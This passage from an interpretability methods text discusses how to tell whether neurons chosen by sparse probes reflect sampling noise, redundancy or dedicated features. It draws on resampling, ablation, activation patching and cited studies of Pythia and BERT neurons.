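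Researchers should fix the rule for choosing each group's representative before the test. The text could report the result as follows: "Every run selected neuron 1, neuron 2 or both, and each predicts the concept about equally well on these texts." The same table should include groups with one member and give that neuron's highest correlation with any other neuron, so that readers can see whether it nearly met the cut-off for joining a group. A supplementary file should give the full table of runs and the group of every neuron, including those that no run selected. Readers could then regroup the neurons at another cut-off without refitting any probes.

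## Deciding whether a list shows noise, redundancy or dedicated neurons

Inclusion frequencies show how stable a neuron list is when the texts change, but not why those neurons are on it. The following five checks, done in order, help distinguish sampling noise, redundancy and dedicated neurons.

1. Run the selector on half-samples and see whether the same neurons return.
2. See whether their correlated groups return. A group's inclusion frequency is never lower than that of its members, so this check can rescue an unstable neuron but can't count against a stable one.
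3. Shuffle the labels and repeat the test. If the lists are about as stable as before, their agreement has little to do with the concept.
4. Remove the selected neurons, run the selector on the rest and train a fresh probe on the new list. If it does nearly as well, the first list was one of several.
5. Change the neurons while the model runs. See whether its output changes, and whether it changes only where the concept is involved.

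The first four checks use stored activations, so they cost little. Only the fifth requires running the model again.

| Neurons return | Groups return | Lists from shuffled labels | Accuracy after removal | Model's output | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Any result | Any result | Too early to test | Sampling noise, or a concept spread over many neurons |
| No | Yes | Less stable | Survives | Test whole groups | Redundancy between near-copies |
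| Yes | Yes | Equally stable | Any result | Too early to test | Agreement unrelated to the concept |
| Yes | Yes | Less stable | Survives | No specific change | A reliable list, but one of several |
| Yes | Yes | Less stable | Falls | No specific change | Information that the probe finds only here, with no sign that the model uses it |
| Yes | Yes | Less stable | Survives or falls | Changes for this concept only | Candidates for dedicated neurons |

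The first row has two possible explanations because a concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons can look like noise. Adding more texts helps distinguish them. If the same groups start to reappear as the dataset grows, the earlier instability was probably noise. If a probe on all the neurons is accurate but no group ever reappears, the information is probably spread across many neurons.

In the last row, accuracy may hold or fall, because removal tests whether a list is unique, not whether its neurons are dedicated. A model could have five neurons that respond only to French and that it uses for French. Removing one would barely change a probe's accuracy, but all five would still be dedicated.

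### Removing the list and selecting again

Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning to find important neurons that a sparse probe has missed. This means repeating the fourth check until no useful neurons are left. In the earlier example with four on-off neurons, the selector might first return {A, B}. After those are removed, it returns {C, D}, which is just as accurate. After those are removed too, no neurons are left to select.

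Accuracy after removal needs a baseline, since random neurons often predict a concept fairly well. Suppose the first list reaches 95%, the second 93%, and random lists of the same length 75%. The first list beats random lists by 20 points and the second by 18, so the second keeps 90% of the first's advantage.

If a list is unstable, removing only the neurons from one run leaves behind those that other runs would have picked. Removing every neuron that any run selected is safer, followed by a second check that removes the whole groups of correlated neurons they belong to. If accuracy holds after the first removal but drops after the second, the redundancy is mostly between near-copies. If it holds after both, other combinations of neurons also carry the information.

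### How much of a single list is unstable

Blicharz and Grunwald publish enough to estimate how many neurons on a single list would fail the first check, with 12 of 15 runs as the threshold. The lower limits given earlier for GPT-2 and Cohere come from a formula that works for all six generators:

(average list length − number of stable neurons) / average list length

| Generator | Average list length | Stable neurons | Unstable share, at least | Unstable share, at most (approximate) |
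|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.1 | 60 | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 84.7 | 60 | 29% | 37% |
| MPT | 61.3 | 52 | 15% | 23% |
| Mistral | 57.8 | 45 | 22% | 28% |
| LLaMA | 63.6 | 48 | 25% | 29% |
| Cohere | 72.3 | 62 | 14% | 21% |

The lower limits assume that every stable neuron appears in every run. A stable neuron can miss up to three runs, which leaves more places for unstable ones. But stable neurons can't miss many runs in total, because the lists would then agree less than they do. The upper limits are a rough calculation worked backward from the average Jaccard values, not a published result.

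Applying these percentages to other lists would be a mistake. Blicharz and Grunwald chose their settings for stability, and their runs have most texts in common. Lists from a weaker penalty, a smaller dataset or entirely new texts would probably be less stable. The percentages also come from one small model, one definition of a neuron and one kind of concept.

The unstable share is also not an error rate, because a neuron that 11 of 15 runs select counts as unstable even though it may carry a real signal and have a near-copy that sometimes takes its place. The estimate does suggest that a single list will contain some replaceable or borderline neurons even under favorable conditions.

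### Stable neurons that may not be dedicated

Blicharz and Grunwald also tested the effect of changing the selected neurons' values. They first trained a second probe, with a squared penalty, on all 9,216 neurons and kept it fixed. Then they used activation patching to replace the selected neurons' values in a human-written text with those from a machine-written text of the same genre. If the fixed probe now classifies the human-written text as machine-written, its decision has flipped.

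Each run used 20 random pairings of texts. The patching test was also repeated in the opposite direction, and the results were compared with those from patching random sets of neurons of the same size. A separate ablation test replaced the selected neurons with their average values.

| Generator | Human texts flipped: selected / random neurons | Machine texts flipped: selected / random neurons | Accuracy lost to ablation (percentage points) |
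|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% / 0.08% | 0.65% / 0.07% | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% / 0.32% | 2.41% / 0.33% | 0.11 |
| MPT | 1.52% / 0.14% | 1.36% / 0.17% | 0.05 |
| Mistral | 1.73% / 0.12% | 1.35% / 0.14% | 0.10 |
| LLaMA | 1.07% / 0.11% | 0.92% / 0.08% | 0.11 |
| Cohere | 8.15% / 0.79% | 5.74% / 0.77% | 1.06 |

Patching the selected neurons flips human-written texts 10 to 16 times as often as patching random ones, but ablating the same neurons causes a drop of at most 0.11 points for five of the six generators. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is redundant.

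Part of the contrast arises because the fixed probe adds the selected neurons' contribution to that of all the others. For example, a human-written text might have contributions of −2 from the selected neurons and −1 from the others, where a negative total means "human". Rescaling has set every neuron's average to 0, so ablation removes the −2 and leaves −1, which still means "human". Patching replaces the −2 with a value typical of machine-written text, say +2, which raises the total to +1 and flips the decision. If the other neurons had contributed −5, neither change would have flipped it.

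Many texts seem to be of this second kind, since even patching leaves the classification of 92% to 99% of human-written texts unchanged. "Easy to inject" is therefore an overstatement. Replacing only the neuron with the largest weight flips the classification of 0.02% to 0.13% of human-written texts, so no single neuron decides the outcome.

Random sets are also an easy comparison to beat. Two probes trained on the same texts will tend to rely on some of the same neurons, so patching the L1 probe's choices should affect the second probe more than patching random neurons does. A harder comparison would rerun the selector without the neurons on the first list and patch the new list it returns. If patching the new list flipped as many texts, the first list would have no special role even for the probe.

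A more basic limitation is that both tests examine only the probe's decision. They edit stored activations from all 12 layers and pass them to the probe. BERT never runs on the edited values, so a change at layer 3 has no effect on layer 4 or on the words that BERT predicts. The tests can therefore identify which neurons the probe relies on, but they can't show that BERT uses any of them to represent machine-written text.

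### How much redundancy the BERT results show

Blicharz and Grunwald did not run the removal check, but they report a similar test in an appendix that compares the L1 probe with ranking neurons individually. For GPT-4, ablating all 491 neurons that individually separate the two kinds of text well lowers the fixed probe's accuracy by only 1.02 points, to about 98%. For MPT, ablating 784 such neurons lowers accuracy by 6.90 points. A refitted probe would probably recover some of this loss, so these results support redundancy well beyond the L1 lists.

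The appendix probably mislabels these figures as the drop from ablating everything outside each list. The L1 figures beside them are identical to those in the main ablation test, and another appendix implies that ablating everything outside the stable set would cause a drop of between 2 and 8 points.

A new probe that uses only the stable neurons nevertheless loses only 1.6 to 4.6 points compared with the probe on all the neurons. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the texts used to test each probe had also helped to choose the stable set in other runs. Still, the stable set seems to be sufficient for fairly accurate detection but not necessary for it.

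Many of these neurons also track ordinary properties of the text, which is another reason to doubt that they are dedicated. Blicharz and Grunwald took the ten stable neurons with the largest weights for each generator and correlated them with word length, sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. Between 31 and 37 of the 40 correlations per generator were statistically significant, and the strongest for each generator was between 0.41 and 0.54 in absolute value.

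The activation of neuron 308 in layer 12, for example, rises with average word length, and the neuron is stable for both GPT-4 and LLaMA. Word length accounts for only 16% to 20% of the variation in its activation, so it isn't simply a word-length neuron, but word length may partly explain why the probe selects it so reliably. Repeating the test on human-written and machine-written texts with matched word lengths would show how much of its signal remains.

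### The best case for dedicated neurons

Gurnee and colleagues present the most convincing examples of seemingly dedicated neurons among these studies. They expected that a model might dedicate a whole neuron to a property of an entire text, such as its language, because such properties help predict almost every word. In the middle layers of the Pythia models, they found MLP neurons that respond almost only to French, Go code or US patent documents.

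Their evidence goes beyond the probe in two ways. They recorded the neurons' values on every token, not just the average over each text, which shows that the French neuron doesn't respond only to, say, French nouns. One Go neuron responds to the token "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. They also set each neuron to zero, which made the model's text predictions worse in the neuron's own context and hardly changed them elsewhere.

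In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, switching off one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, it raised the error by only 0.2%. The effect fell roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. With only two models to compare, this could be a coincidence, but larger models may spread the same work over more neurons. Switching off a neuron that is specific to French could then have little effect on the prediction error.

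Gurnee and colleagues stress that they can't prove a neuron responds to only one thing, because a rare second meaning might not show up even in a very large sample of text. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate on comments. These exceptions fit the proposed roles fairly well, but they show that the categories the neurons respond to don't exactly match ours.

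Several other neurons in the same paper look dedicated on the probing data and turn out not to be:

- Some early-layer neurons almost perfectly separate a two-word term, such as "prime factors", from phrases that contain only one of its words. On a broader set of texts, they respond to many unrelated phrases.
- A neuron for the titles of scientific papers has an F1 score above 0.95, but titles account for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest comes from section headings.
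- A neuron that the probe picked for ice hockey players appears to respond to Canada.
- Neurons that predict a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers when the researchers switched them off one at a time.

Resampling the probing data would not have exposed any of these problems, because the probe could select all four kinds of neuron in every half-sample. Detecting the first three requires a broader set of texts, and detecting the last requires an intervention.

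Later work supports specialization more clearly for sets of neurons than for single neurons. In *RACE*, for instance, switching off a filtered set of about 97 code neurons per layer did far more damage to programming than to ordinary text. That is good evidence that the set is specialized, but it doesn't show that each neuron is dedicated.

### Information that is present but unused

In the opposing case, a probe finds information that the model carries but does not use. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing neurons in a multilingual BERT and letting the remaining layers run, so they measured the effect on the model's own predictions. They wanted to change only one grammatical attribute of a word. For example, changing the tense of "makes" should give "made", not "make" or "prepared".

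Setting neurons to zero revealed little. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be zeroed without changing the predicted words, as could between 200 and 300 in layers 7 and 12. When errors did appear, the new predictions were mostly very common words or punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

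They had more success moving neurons toward the values typical of the desired attribute. For neuron *j*, the new value is

h_j + α_j (q_j(new) − q_j(old))

where h_j is the neuron's current value, q_j is its average over words with the old or new attribute, and α_j sets the size of the step. It was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and fell toward 0 further down the ranking. For Spanish gender at layer 2, moving 50 neurons gave the same word with a different gender in 37% of cases. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never did so and caused errors in only 1% of cases.

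One of their probes, which assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve, is an especially clear example of the difference between information that is present in neurons and information the model uses. Its ranking was the best for probing with small sets of neurons but usually did worst when they shifted the neurons' values. A classifier could read the attribute from the neurons it selected, but those neurons were less useful for changing the model's output.

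The same experiment is weaker evidence that the mean-difference ranking, which usually did best, finds the neurons that the model uses most. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it produces larger changes by design. A step eight times the normal difference may also push neurons to values that never occur in ordinary text. A fairer comparison would apply the same total change to the neurons each ranking selects.

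The hallucination neurons described earlier fall between the two cases, because suppressing them had an effect but nothing showed that they were unique. A stable list from a probe is not evidence that the neurons are specific or that the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence of both for their context neurons.

### Fixing the neuron and resampling the concept

All the checks so far start with a concept and look for neurons. You can also start with a neuron and resample the texts to see whether the same concept still describes it best. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) developed such a test for image models in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They score each candidate concept by its similarity to the neuron's activations, repeat this on bootstrap samples of the probing data, and return a set of concepts that contains the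 true one with a guaranteed probability.

Combining this test with an ordinary stability test separates cases that either test alone would confuse.

| | The same concept returns for the neuron | Different concepts return for the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The same neuron returns for the concept | Candidate for a dedicated neuron | Neuron with a broader or mixed role |
| Different neurons return for the concept | Near-copies that all track the concept | Noise, or no neuron that matches the concept well |

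The lower left cell is the most useful for neuron lists. If two neurons with nearly identical activations replace each other on the list for French, but "French" is always the best description of both, the list is unstable because the neurons are redundant, not because they are irrelevant.

The test compares only the concepts it is given. If the candidates are five sports, "ice hockey" might be the best match for the Canadian neuron in every resample, so the candidates should also include broader, narrower and merely associated concepts.

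Yan and colleagues also prove how close the chosen concept is to the best one in the candidate list. If accuracy measures similarity, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2 √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

for *m* candidate concepts and *n* independent inputs. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this is 4.6 percentage points. For AUROC, one has to divide by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If that share is 10% for the rarest candidate, the limit grows to about 15 points. If it is 0.1%, the formula gives more than 100 points, so the guarantee is empty.

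Accuracy can also fail to distinguish between rare concepts. In one simulation, a neuron is active on 5% of inputs and detects 90% of the cases of a concept that occurs in 0.1% of them. Its accuracy for that concept is 95.08%. A concept that never occurs would score 95%, because the neuron is inactive on 95% of inputs. Accuracy can therefore be easy to estimate precisely and still be almost useless for identifying which concept fits.

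The theorem guarantees only that the selected candidate scores close to the best one. The same reasoning applies if we fix one concept and search through neurons, each turned into a yes-or-no classifier by a fixed threshold. With 9,216 neurons and 7,500 texts, the chosen neuron's accuracy would be within about 6 percentage points of the best neuron's. Many neurons could fall within that margin, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the same one to score highest on new texts.

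### What published papers report

The 2023 preprint by Gurnee and colleagues does not include the stability test that Blicharz and Grunwald attribute to it. It studies seven Pythia models, not GPT-2 and LLaMA as they say. The preprint does report accuracy on texts outside the training data, but a probe can be accurate on those texts even if it selects different neurons each time it is trained.

Antverg and Belinkov don't rerun a ranking on resampled words or test whether random labels give equally stable lists. They are strongest on the fifth check, because they measure the effect on the model's own output.

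Blicharz and Grunwald report much more about resampling, including list lengths and the number of stable neurons, but they don't test correlated groups, shuffled labels or a second selection after removal. Their interventions affect only the probe. So none of the three papers runs all five checks, though each provides something the others lack.

The studies of safety neurons and protein models also repeated their selection. When a paper doesn't mention repeated selection, readers should assume its list comes from a single run.
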